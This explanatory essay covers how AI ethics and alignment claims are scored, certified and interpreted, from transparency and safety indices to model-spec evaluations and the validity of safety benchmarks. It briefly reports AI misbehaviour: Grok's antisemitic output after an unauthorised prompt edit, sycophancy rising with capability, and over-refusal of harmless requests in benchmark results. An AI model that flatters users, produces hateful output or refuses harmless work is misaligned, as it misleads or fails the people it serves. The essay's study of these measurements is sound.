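# Scoring, certifying and interpreting AI ethics claims

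## What an AI ethics claim is, and three ways to judge it

An AI ethics claim is a public statement that an organisation or an AI system meets, or will meet, an ethical or alignment standard. Alignment here means that a system behaves according to values or intentions people have set for it. Companies make these claims on product pages, in lists of principles, in promises to governments and in the technical documents they publish with new models. Most people who must rely on a claim cannot inspect the system behind it. A job applicant never sees the software that sorted her application, and the employer who bought it usually has little more than the vendor's description. Someone else has to do the checking, and can report the result as a score, a certificate or a reasoned written assessment.

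In the late 2010s, before there were methods for judging AI ethics claims, companies, governments and professional bodies published lists of principles for AI. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) cites a 2019 count of 84 such documents, most published after 2016. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) objected that outsiders were often poorly placed to check a developer's conduct against its principles. It asked developers instead for "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. In the same year the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the standards body VDE proposed an ethics label for AI systems, an early attempt to make the principles measurable. In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index graded named developers of large AI models on what they disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good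 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed that index's model to score 16 companies on promises made to the US government.

### Four kinds of claim

In a statement of principle, such as "we value fairness", an organisation says what it cares about. No test of its software could refute that statement. Rees and Müller compare the demand for "robust" AI, which appears in several of the documents they read, to telling a person to be good. Any evidence that the organisation holds the principle comes from its decisions, such as whether it turned down a contract, delayed a release or paid for work that the principle required but the market did not. Outsiders seldom see records of these decisions. They can check more when a document also sets out specific requirements under its principles, as all four documents that Rees and Müller compare do to some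 extent.

A commitment concerns future conduct, and an organisation can keep or break it. Most of the sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list begin with "We will". The evidence that a commitment was kept consists of a stated act, a date and a record that the act took place. The commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 often didn't specify an act. In one, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but a reader can't tell when a company has done that. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, and gave a point only where the company itself had published sufficient documentation by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores are good evidence about disclosure but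 weaker evidence about conduct, because a zero on weight security can mean either that a company does little to protect its weights or that it doesn't publish how it protects them, which would be a defensible policy. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments.

A factual claim describes a system as it is now, such as that its servers are secure or that its error rate is the same for men and women. Test results, design documents, development records and experience with earlier versions can all count as evidence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have an established method for organizing this evidence. They break the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and write out the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. Brundage and colleagues drew inspiration from this method for their work on claims about AI. The written argument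 matters because a test result supports very little on its own. For example, equal error rates among last year's applicants support a claim about next year's only if the two groups are similar, and that assumption has to be stated so that others can dispute it.

An alignment claim holds that a model behaves in line with a set of stated values. OpenAI publishes such values in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. The standard is therefore the developer's own prose, and the claim covers every conversation a user might start. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the evidence into two kinds. Behavioural evidence is what the model is observed to do. Process evidence is what the developer does to keep the model in line, including how it trains and tests the model, who is accountable for the result and who can change the settings. An assessor needs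 both, because tests of behaviour can miss faults that arise later. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments because of an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. Behavioural tests run before the change could not have shown the fault, but checking who could edit the prompt might have.

Developers and outsiders have both begun to publish behavioural evidence. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations and found compliance rates from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, including its own. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, tested whether each developer's model follows that developer's own document, as judged by another of the developer's models. Anthropic's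 model reached about 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These rates are hard to compare because each company had a different document and a different judge. Google's document was a set of 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan finds it unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. The 64% may therefore measure compliance with a standard that Google no longer claims to meet.

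One document can contain several kinds of claim. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly" and as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of the present. The Spec also contains the company's general goals, which are principles, and commitments, such as never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. An assessor has to classify the claims in such a document sentence by sentence.

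### The hiring tool

A hypothetical company sells software for screening job applicants. The tool reads applications, rates each applicant and proposes a shortlist to a recruiter. The company states on its website that the tool is fair, explains its decisions and stays under human control. A city council that receives several thousand job applications a year is considering buying it.

"Explains its decisions" is a factual claim. The council can easily check whether an explanation appears on the screen, but it is much harder to check whether the explanation gives the real reason for the rating. "Stays under human control" is partly a fact about the present version and partly a commitment, since the company could change the default settings in the next update. "Fair" is close to a statement of principle until the company says in what respect the tool is fair, and between whom. The sentence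 contains no alignment claim, but it would if the company added that the language model inside the tool follows a published code of conduct.

### Terms of measurement

Nobody can observe fairness directly. Social scientists call such a quality a *construct*, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that measuring a construct means inferring it from things people can observe. An observable fact used this way is an *indicator*. For the hiring tool, the share of women on the shortlist could be an indicator of fairness, and the number of times recruiters overrule the tool could be an indicator of human control.

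Before choosing indicators, the assessor has to decide what the construct means. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as an essentially contested construct, one that people understand in several ways, some of them in conflict. One member of the council may want men and women to reach the shortlist in equal proportion, while another may want equally qualified applicants to get equal results. If qualifications differ between the men and women who apply, the tool can meet one member's standard but not the other's, and more data will not settle which of them is right. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) therefore treats defining the construct as a separate step, which comes before setting rules for labelling and scoring and then applying those rules to data.

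*Validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it names. *Reliability* is how consistently different assessors, or one assessor at different times, reach the same result on the same evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, links systematic error to reduced validity and random error to reduced reliability. A remedy for one kind of error may not reduce the other. For example, Guo and Wolfe have their grader mark every response five times and keep the median, which evens out random variation but does not correct for a grader that misreads the rule every time.

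Ahmed and colleagues found a misreading of this sort. Under a rule in OpenAI's document on preventing imminent harm, the model should give a disclaimer and generic advice. Model judges marked down answers that gave CPR instructions, which might have saved someone, for going beyond generic advice. As a result, most models scored low on preventing harm.

Human readers also interpret the same text differently. Rees and Müller found no principle of fairness in the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI because they took the three headings "lawful", "ethical" and "robust" as the principles. *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020) lists fairness among the four pillars of the same guidelines.

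Finally, *aggregation* means combining several indicators or grades into one result. The assessor has to decide how much each one counts, and even a plain average involves that decision because it gives them all equal weight.

### Three methods

| Method | What goes in | What the assessor does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A fixed list of indicators, the same for every company or system | Grades each indicator and usually combines the grades | A number, often next to the numbers of competitors |
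| Certificate | A written standard and evidence about each of its requirements | Decides whether the system or organisation meets the standard | A pass for a stated scope and time, or no pass |
| Interpretive assessment | The claim, documents, interviews, use of the system, knowledge of the setting | Works out what the claim means in that setting and weighs the evidence | A written judgement with reasons |

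The methods differ more in their results than in how assessors work. A certifier may have to weigh a long argument before giving a pass. Brundage and colleagues mention regulators who grant a safety certificate only after a written case for the system's safety has satisfied them. Interpretive assessors, for their part, sometimes use forms. Brusseau belonged to a team of philosophers, engineers and doctors that examined a heart-diagnosis device in an early use of the Z-Inspection process. The team gave no score, but it needed a short rubric to end its debates.

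The city council would learn something different about the hiring tool from each method. All the findings that follow are invented.

The council learns from a scoring organisation that the tool has 74 points out of 100 and ranks third among eleven products. If the organisation also publishes the component scores, the council sees that 74 is the plain average of 88 for fairness, 81 for explanation and 53 for human control. It can compare products within minutes and knows which areas to ask the vendor about. It still has to work out for itself whether a 53 for human control is tolerable for a public employer.

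A certificate shows the council that a named certifier found, on a given date, that version 4 of the tool met a named standard. That may be all a procurement officer needs to proceed. The council does not learn whether the tool passed comfortably or barely, and it must rely on the vendor's claims about version 5. It also has to read the standard to find out which meaning of fairness the certifier applied.

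The interpretive assessment is twenty pages long. The assessors sat with recruiters and noticed that rejected applicants appear only on a second screen, which hardly anyone opens. They conclude that the tool is under human control when it shortlists applicants but largely not when it rejects them, and they advise the council to have someone read a sample of the rejections every week. The council now knows what to change, but not how the other ten products would have fared.

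### Four refusals

Some assessors say that they do not score, by which they may mean that they refuse to add up grades, to rank, to certify, or to judge at all. Most frameworks of this kind exclude only some of these practices.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung proposed a label with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, rather than a single yes-or-no seal. The label was modelled on the European energy label for household appliances so that buyers could compare products. A buyer who cares most about privacy, for example, could rank the whole market on that rating.

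The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests AI systems but has refused to certify them as safe. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance of safety. That objection could lapse as testing improves, but better tests would not resolve the objection of an assessor who refuses to add scores for privacy and justice together because the two have no common scale.

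The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI that neither ranks nor certifies companies. Companies answer a common set of questions about the code's 11 actions, and readers can compare the answers themselves. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that the first round brought in 25 reports. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD emphasises that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Of these frameworks, this one comes closest to not judging at all, since publishing a report implies no judgement about whether its contents are true or sufficient.

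Interpretive assessment does not go that far. Brusseau writes that his team's evaluation aimed more to engage with the ethical problems than to solve them, but the team still had to judge together which problems were serious enough to put before the manufacturer.

Guo and Wolfe publish one overall percentage for each model but advise readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, because the test conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur in real use. They recommend comparing the models with one another, section by section.

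## How a score is built from indicators, grades and weights

To build a score, someone chooses a construct to measure, picks indicators for it, collects evidence, grades the evidence, sets weights, combines the grades and publishes the result. Each step includes a decision about what matters or how much is enough that evidence alone cannot settle. Three instruments for judging AI systems and companies differ at almost every step.

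*From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed an ethics label that would rate an AI system from A to G on each of six values. It came from the AI Ethics Impact Group, a panel led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a total out of 100 for what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on safety.

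### From the construct to the indicators

The label's method has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion defines what would fulfil a value. For the value of transparency, one criterion is disclosure of where the data came from. An indicator is a question that lets an assessor check a criterion, such as whether the developer has documented the data's origin. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For this question they are full logging of all training and operating data, logging by an intermediary such as the data supplier, only a summary of data use, and no logging. The group's worked example for transparency has three criteria and twelve indicators.

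According to the AI Ethics Impact Group, nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one, so people have to negotiate the content of all four. In an example the group borrows, the people who drink from a lake and the people who fish in it all want good water quality, but a low phosphate level suits the drinkers better than the fish. The same phosphate reading can therefore count for or against the lake, depending on whose criterion the assessor adopts.

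The Future of Life Institute aims to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI. It divides its assessment into six domains with a total of 37 indicators. One domain, existential safety, covers how a company prepares for extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this preparation, but includes it because it considers such planning urgent. Someone who thought these risks remote would leave the domain out, which would raise the total scores of at least the top six companies because existential safety lowers their averages.

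Single indicators can also reflect contested views. Under information sharing, the institute records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could be very open about its risks and still disagree with that statement. Under current harms, four of the nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks that other research groups designed, so the index also depends on those groups' decisions about what to test and how to score it.

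Wan and colleagues define transparency through 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. They narrowed several questions after talking to companies that had disclosed nothing. For instance, they now ask for a developer's five largest sources of licensed data instead of every source.

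### Evidence

Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index reported on themselves. For the other six, Wan and colleagues searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same search separately. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on 8. Extra information does not always earn a point, but these differences are large on a 100-point scale. A company that publishes its policies in scattered places could lose points because nobody found them.

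The team then sent every company its provisional scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their total scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that the effort a company puts into the index considerably affects its score.

The builder also has to decide how to score an indicator when a developer discloses nothing about it. In a transparency index, it is reasonable to give no point. Wan and colleagues make an exception when the developer doesn't have the information and names the party that does. A company that trains its model on rented servers can earn the point for energy use this way without stating a figure.

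A company's silence is as hard to interpret in a safety index as the zeros that Wang and colleagues gave for weight security. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It relies mainly on public documents and assumes that official reports are truthful. To fill gaps, it sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators.

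### Grades

Wan and colleagues grade every indicator as 0 or 1, and each comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. What an indicator requires can change while its topic stays the same. Under the earlier rules, a company earned the capabilities point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training that prepares a model for use.

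When an indicator has only two possible grades, a company that answers can score the same as one that doesn't. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives OpenAI a 0 for data acquisition methods, even though OpenAI had stated that it used publicly available data, data from partners, and data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

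Two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. This high agreement still left an average of about 11 disputed points per company. If the same scorer had given the higher score in every dispute over a company, the two scorers' totals for it would have differed by about 11 points.

The label's ranked lists of observables allow finer grades, and someone has to decide the ranking. For the question of who can get information about a system's data and model, the group ranks "everyone" highest, followed by all people directly affected, then intermediaries such as regulators, researchers and courts, and finally nobody. A developer that gives a regulator full access but the public none would therefore get the second-lowest grade. Someone who trusts a regulator's expertise more than public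 scrutiny might well swap the middle two grades.

The safety index's published results don't include grades for its 37 indicators, which serve as headings for the evidence. Seven outside experts read that evidence and gave each company a letter grade for a whole domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, B is 3.0, C is 2.0 and D- is 0.7. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except at the bottom, where the step from F to D- is 0.7. An expert who moves a company from F to D- adds more than twice as much as one who moves it from D- to D. That may be sensible if doing something is a bigger step than doing slightly more, but the difference comes from the conversion scale rather than the experts' judgment.

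### Weights

The transparency index gives each indicator one point and adds them up, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators cover it. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its data and three cover its accountability arrangements, including whistleblower protection, so data acquisition counts four times as much. A reader who thinks accountability matters more would have to recalculate the total with different weights.

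In the safety index, the experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain and then averages the six domain results, so every domain makes up a sixth of the total. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count for about 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator for about 1.7%.

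This freedom lets an expert respond to unforeseen facts that a fixed scheme would leave out. It also means that one indicator can have different weights for different companies. The institute added military use of AI to its indicators in this edition, and reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only in Anthropic's case. The institute also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were pursuing defence partnerships.

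### Two ways to take an average

Let x₁ to xₙ be the scores on n components and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the weighted geometric mean is

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

where each score has its weight as an exponent. With two components and equal weights, G is the square root of their product.

Suppose that firm X scores 80 for fairness and 40 for human control, and firm Y scores 50 and 65.

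| Rule | Firm X | Firm Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 60 | 57.5 | X |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.4 for fairness and 0.6 for human control | 56 | 59 | Y |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.6 | 57.0 | Y |

Neither firm changed anything between the rows. With the arithmetic mean, Y takes the lead when the weight of fairness falls below 5/11 (about 0.45). Few people could give a reason for a weight of 0.5 that wouldn't equally justify 0.45 or 0.4.

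The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. If X's score for human control fell from 40 to 30, ten more points for fairness would restore its average. With the geometric mean, X would need a fairness score of about 107 to make up the same loss, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Someone who believes that a fair tool is of little use when nobody can overrule it has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, but whether that belief is right is an ethical question.

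The geometric mean is often close to the arithmetic mean. For the hiring tool, the arithmetic mean was 74 and the geometric mean is about 72. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. In the transparency index, Midjourney, which makes image models, scored 14 points overall but none of the 34 available for upstream resources. A geometric mean across the index's three groups would give it 0, the same as a company that disclosed nothing.

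The AI Ethics Impact Group limits compensation more than either formula does. It treats indicators as necessary conditions for fulfilling a criterion and lets nobody weigh them against each other or substitute one for another. It does let assessors relate the observed values across indicators, and this can include "killer" effects, where a value beyond an agreed limit decides the result. For example, if the minimum for human control were 45, X would fail no matter how fair it was.

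The label also doesn't combine its six values into a total score. A separate risk matrix sorts AI uses into five classes by how much harm a system could do and how much people depend on its decision. The rating describes the system but doesn't determine what is acceptable. Regulators could do that by requiring higher ratings for riskier uses.

### Scoring a model against its developer's rules

When a score measures how well a model follows a published specification, the developer has defined what is being measured. Ahmed and colleagues divided each developer's document into separate statements, 46 from OpenAI's, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to write test prompts. One scenario, for the rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. They kept 20 prompts for each statement, 2,360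 in all. They then gave a judge model the statement, examples of good and bad conduct, and the tested model's answer, and it returned true or false. The score is the share of answers marked true.

The prompts were chosen to draw out a range of compliant and non-compliant answers. OpenAI's 76% therefore depends on how hard those prompts were, and it does not estimate how often its model follows the rules in everyday use.

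The fixed number of prompts also gives every statement in a document the same weight. OpenAI's rule that a refusal should typically take one sentence counts as much as its rule on preventing imminent harm. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's own models on this document overall but did poorly on the style rule about refusals, because many of their refusals were long and could come across as judgemental. A heavier weight on style would shrink Anthropic's lead, and a heavier weight on harm would make the score depend more on a statement that the judges had misread.

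In OpenAI's own evaluation, Guo and Wolfe use test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec and mostly present simple, everyday situations. Each conversation comes with a short note on what compliance would mean, and the researchers checked these notes against answers that people had already labelled. The grader marks each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. An answer that narrowly misses the standard counts as a failure, as does one that ignores it completely, so two models with the same compliance rate may fail in very different ways.

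The resulting percentages support only rough comparisons. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, a gap of about 18 conversations out of 596. Chan warns that even a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean nothing. Some rules are also easier to keep and check than others. For example, a ban on certain content is simpler to test than an instruction to balance two principles. A low score may therefore reflect a difficult rule more than a lack of effort.

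### Publishing more digits than the evidence supports

After grading, the builder decides how much detail to publish. Wan and colleagues publish a report on each company with the score for every indicator, so readers can try other weights. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gives a letter grade for each domain, an overall letter grade and a total to two decimal places, but the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

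In July 2026 that scorecard ranked the Chinese company Z.ai fifth with 0.88 and its competitor Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Yet Alibaba Cloud had the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance.

| Domain | Z.ai, published | Alibaba Cloud, published | Z.ai, invented average | Alibaba Cloud, invented average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | 0.60 | 0.50 |
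| Current harms | C- | C- | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Existential safety | F | F | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Information sharing | D | D | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Total | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Converting the published letter grades back into numbers and averaging them gives 0.57 for Z.ai and 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud. Both averages are well below the published totals, which rank Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud.

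Rounding can explain this. The institute appears to round averages down to the next letter. Anthropic gets a C+ for a total of 2.66, only 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI gets an F for 0.65, although a D- begins at 0.7. If the domain letters follow the same rule, an F can mean any average from 0 to just under 0.7. The total, however, comes from the unrounded averages. The table uses invented figures that fit every published letter and both totals. In this example, Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.10 in governance and gets a better letter there. Z.ai's leads in three other domains add up to 0.16, but both companies get the same letters in those domains.

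Rounding down also fits the whole scorecard, since each of the nine companies' totals lies within the range that its six letter grades would then allow. Rounding to the nearest letter would not fit, because Z.ai's total is above 0.82, the highest that method would allow.

A clerical error remains possible, since the report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index also describes a scale of whole letters, while the full report uses pluses and minuses. Readers could check the ranking if the institute published the domain averages.

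Even if both totals are correct, the second decimal place is no basis for ranking the two companies. At most seven experts graded any domain. If one of them had raised one company's grade in one domain from F to D-, the domain average would have risen by at least 0.1 and the total by at least 0.017. The published gap is 0.01, so that change could have put Alibaba Cloud ahead. A buyer choosing between the two should treat them as tied.

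## Whether the score measures what its name says

Assessors can agree on a score and still be wrong about what it measures. Suppose every assessor who repeated the exercise also gave the hypothetical hiring tool 88 points for fairness. The score would be reliable, but it might reflect how well the vendor documents its software rather than how fairly the tool treats applicants.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity, three of which are useful to a buyer like the council.

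Content validity concerns whether the indicators cover the construct. A fairness score based only on the numbers of men and women on the shortlist does not cover age or disability, though the council must also treat older and disabled applicants fairly.

A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. To check this, the council could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whether products with high fairness scores treat both applications in each pair the same.

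A score has discriminant validity when it does not agree closely with measures of something else. If the fairness scores of all eleven products rose with the length of their manuals, the score would probably be measuring documentation.

### Content: the ETHICS benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ETHICS is probably the most cited benchmark for the ethical abilities of language models. It compares a model's answers about short scenarios with labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) audits three of the benchmark's categories, named after utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Roughly, utilitarians judge acts by the well-being they produce, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character they express.

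The auditors mainly object that the questions don't separate these theories. In the utilitarianism category, a model rates how pleasant two scenarios are. In the deontology category it applies moral rules, and in the virtue category it identifies character traits. But a utilitarian can also endorse rules, if following them has the best consequences, and every plausible theory can give character a role. A question about deontology would have to test whether the model understands why a rule holds, but the ETHICS questions test only whether it can apply the rule. Pleasantness is also too narrow a measure for utilitarianism, since many utilitarians value things besides pleasure.

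The two auditors, both trained as academic philosophers, then relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each category. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. Another 18% of the deontology prompts required no ethical reasoning, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

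With a sample of 100, the 19% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 28%. It also measures disagreement, which doesn't prove the labels wrong. The auditors don't report how often they agreed with each other, and a philosopher has no obvious advantage over a crowdworker in judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Even so, a model that always sided with the auditors would have scored only 81% on the utilitarianism pairs, so above that level a higher score may mean closer agreement with crowdworkers rather than better judgement. The 18% is stronger evidence against the benchmark, since anyone can check whether a question requires ethics.

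Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest starting instead from questionnaires that psychologists have validated across cultures. They also doubt that knowing moral theory leads to moral behaviour, in people or models.

### Agreement: safety benchmarks compared with one another

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied the convergent test to 56 benchmarks by comparing how they ranked the same models. Benchmarks named for the same capability ranked models in consistently similar orders, but those named for the same safety concept did not. According to the paper, this is not proof of poor construction, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

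*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) identified the abilities underlying the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. It used a statistical method from exam design that estimates a test-taker's ability from its answers to individual questions. A single ability explained 47% of the variation in the results and fitted them poorly, while three abilities explained 77%.

Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlated negatively with the other two (between -0.67 and -0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more of the harmless ones.

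Averaging these three benchmarks into a "safety score" would give two-thirds of the weight to refusing and one-third to not refusing needlessly. Adding another refusal benchmark would favour strict models further, even if nobody had decided that strictness mattered more. Separate scores for the two abilities would avoid this.

### Difference: safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the discriminant test in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated the single dimension along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on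 that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and -100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
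| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical restraint in text-based games | -49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | -66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS tracked general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracked another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Ren's colleagues included Basart and Hendrycks, who had helped create ETHICS, so the ETHICS result counted against their own work.

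The more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they also more often told users what they wanted to hear. A company could therefore report a rising ETHICS score while its models' conduct got worse in that respect.

A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model needs knowledge to answer truthfully, so even a good measure of truthfulness would probably rise with capability. But the correlation weakens a claim that the developer's safety work raised the score, since a larger model might have scored higher without that work.

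The choice of formula can also decide what a score measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answers and *p* is the share of them that are right, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is 85% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. One that is 60% confident and right exactly 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model is perfectly calibrated but gets a much worse score because it is less accurate. Among the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score. With a measure based only on the first part, it was 20.1%.

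These correlations date from 2024, when models such as Llama-3 70B were among the most capable in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined the same question for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A small group of models had seemed to show a trade-off between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, and R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise risky actions by agents, but the trade-off disappeared in a group of 18 models. The paper also looked for a general safety quality behind the scores and did not find enough evidence to infer one. The analysis was also sensitive to the source of the capability figures. MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a loading of 0.74 with harmonised results but only 0.42 with results reported by the models' providers.

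### What the critics of benchmarks have counted

A benchmark can pass the discriminant test and still fail on content validity. CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes, had only a 28.5% correlation with capability. But an earlier analysis of four fairness benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, found that the benchmarks left concepts such as "stereotypes" and "offensive language" unspecified.

That analysis is one of about 110 publications covered in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They started from one critical paper, followed its references and citations, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including weak construct validity and gaming. The review still lists ETHICS among widely used safety benchmarks, a year after the philosophers' audit. It can show what problems benchmarks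 have, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers deliberately collected papers about benchmarks' shortcomings.

*EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who screened 46,114 articles from six major machine-learning and language-processing venues and examined 445 that dealt with benchmarks. Of these, 27% used convenience sampling, meaning they drew on material that was easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance.

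### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks, like the tests of models against their developers' rules, now rely on a language model to grade answers. A natural check on such a judge is to have people grade the same answers, but a raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. The judge that Ahmed and colleagues used for OpenAI's model passed about 76% of its answers. A judge and a person who each passed that share at random would agree 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

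κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

An overall figure can also hide a serious error on one rule. If a judge got every answer wrong under one of the 46 equally weighted statements from OpenAI's document, and every other answer right, it would still agree with people 98% of the time. The misjudged statement could be the one on preventing imminent harm, as in the CPR example. Anyone who relies on a model judge should therefore ask how often it agrees with people on each rule.

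The human labels may also be poor. A judge that reproduced every crowdworker label in ETHICS would have a perfect score for agreement with humans, but it would still disagree with the two philosophers on some labels.

Ren and colleagues offer an indirect comparison of model and human judges. MT-Bench, which language models grade, correlated 78.7% with capability, against 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Model judges may reward capability more than people do, but the two benchmarks also use different questions, which could explain the gap.

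### Why raters of companies disagree

Investors have long bought ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six agencies that sell them. It sorts the agencies' indicators into common categories and divides the disagreement between their ratings into three parts, which are differences in scope (which topics they rate), weight (how much importance they give each topic) and measurement (how they assess the same topic). As an example of a measurement difference, one agency might judge whistleblower protection by reading a company's policy and another by counting complaints of retaliation.

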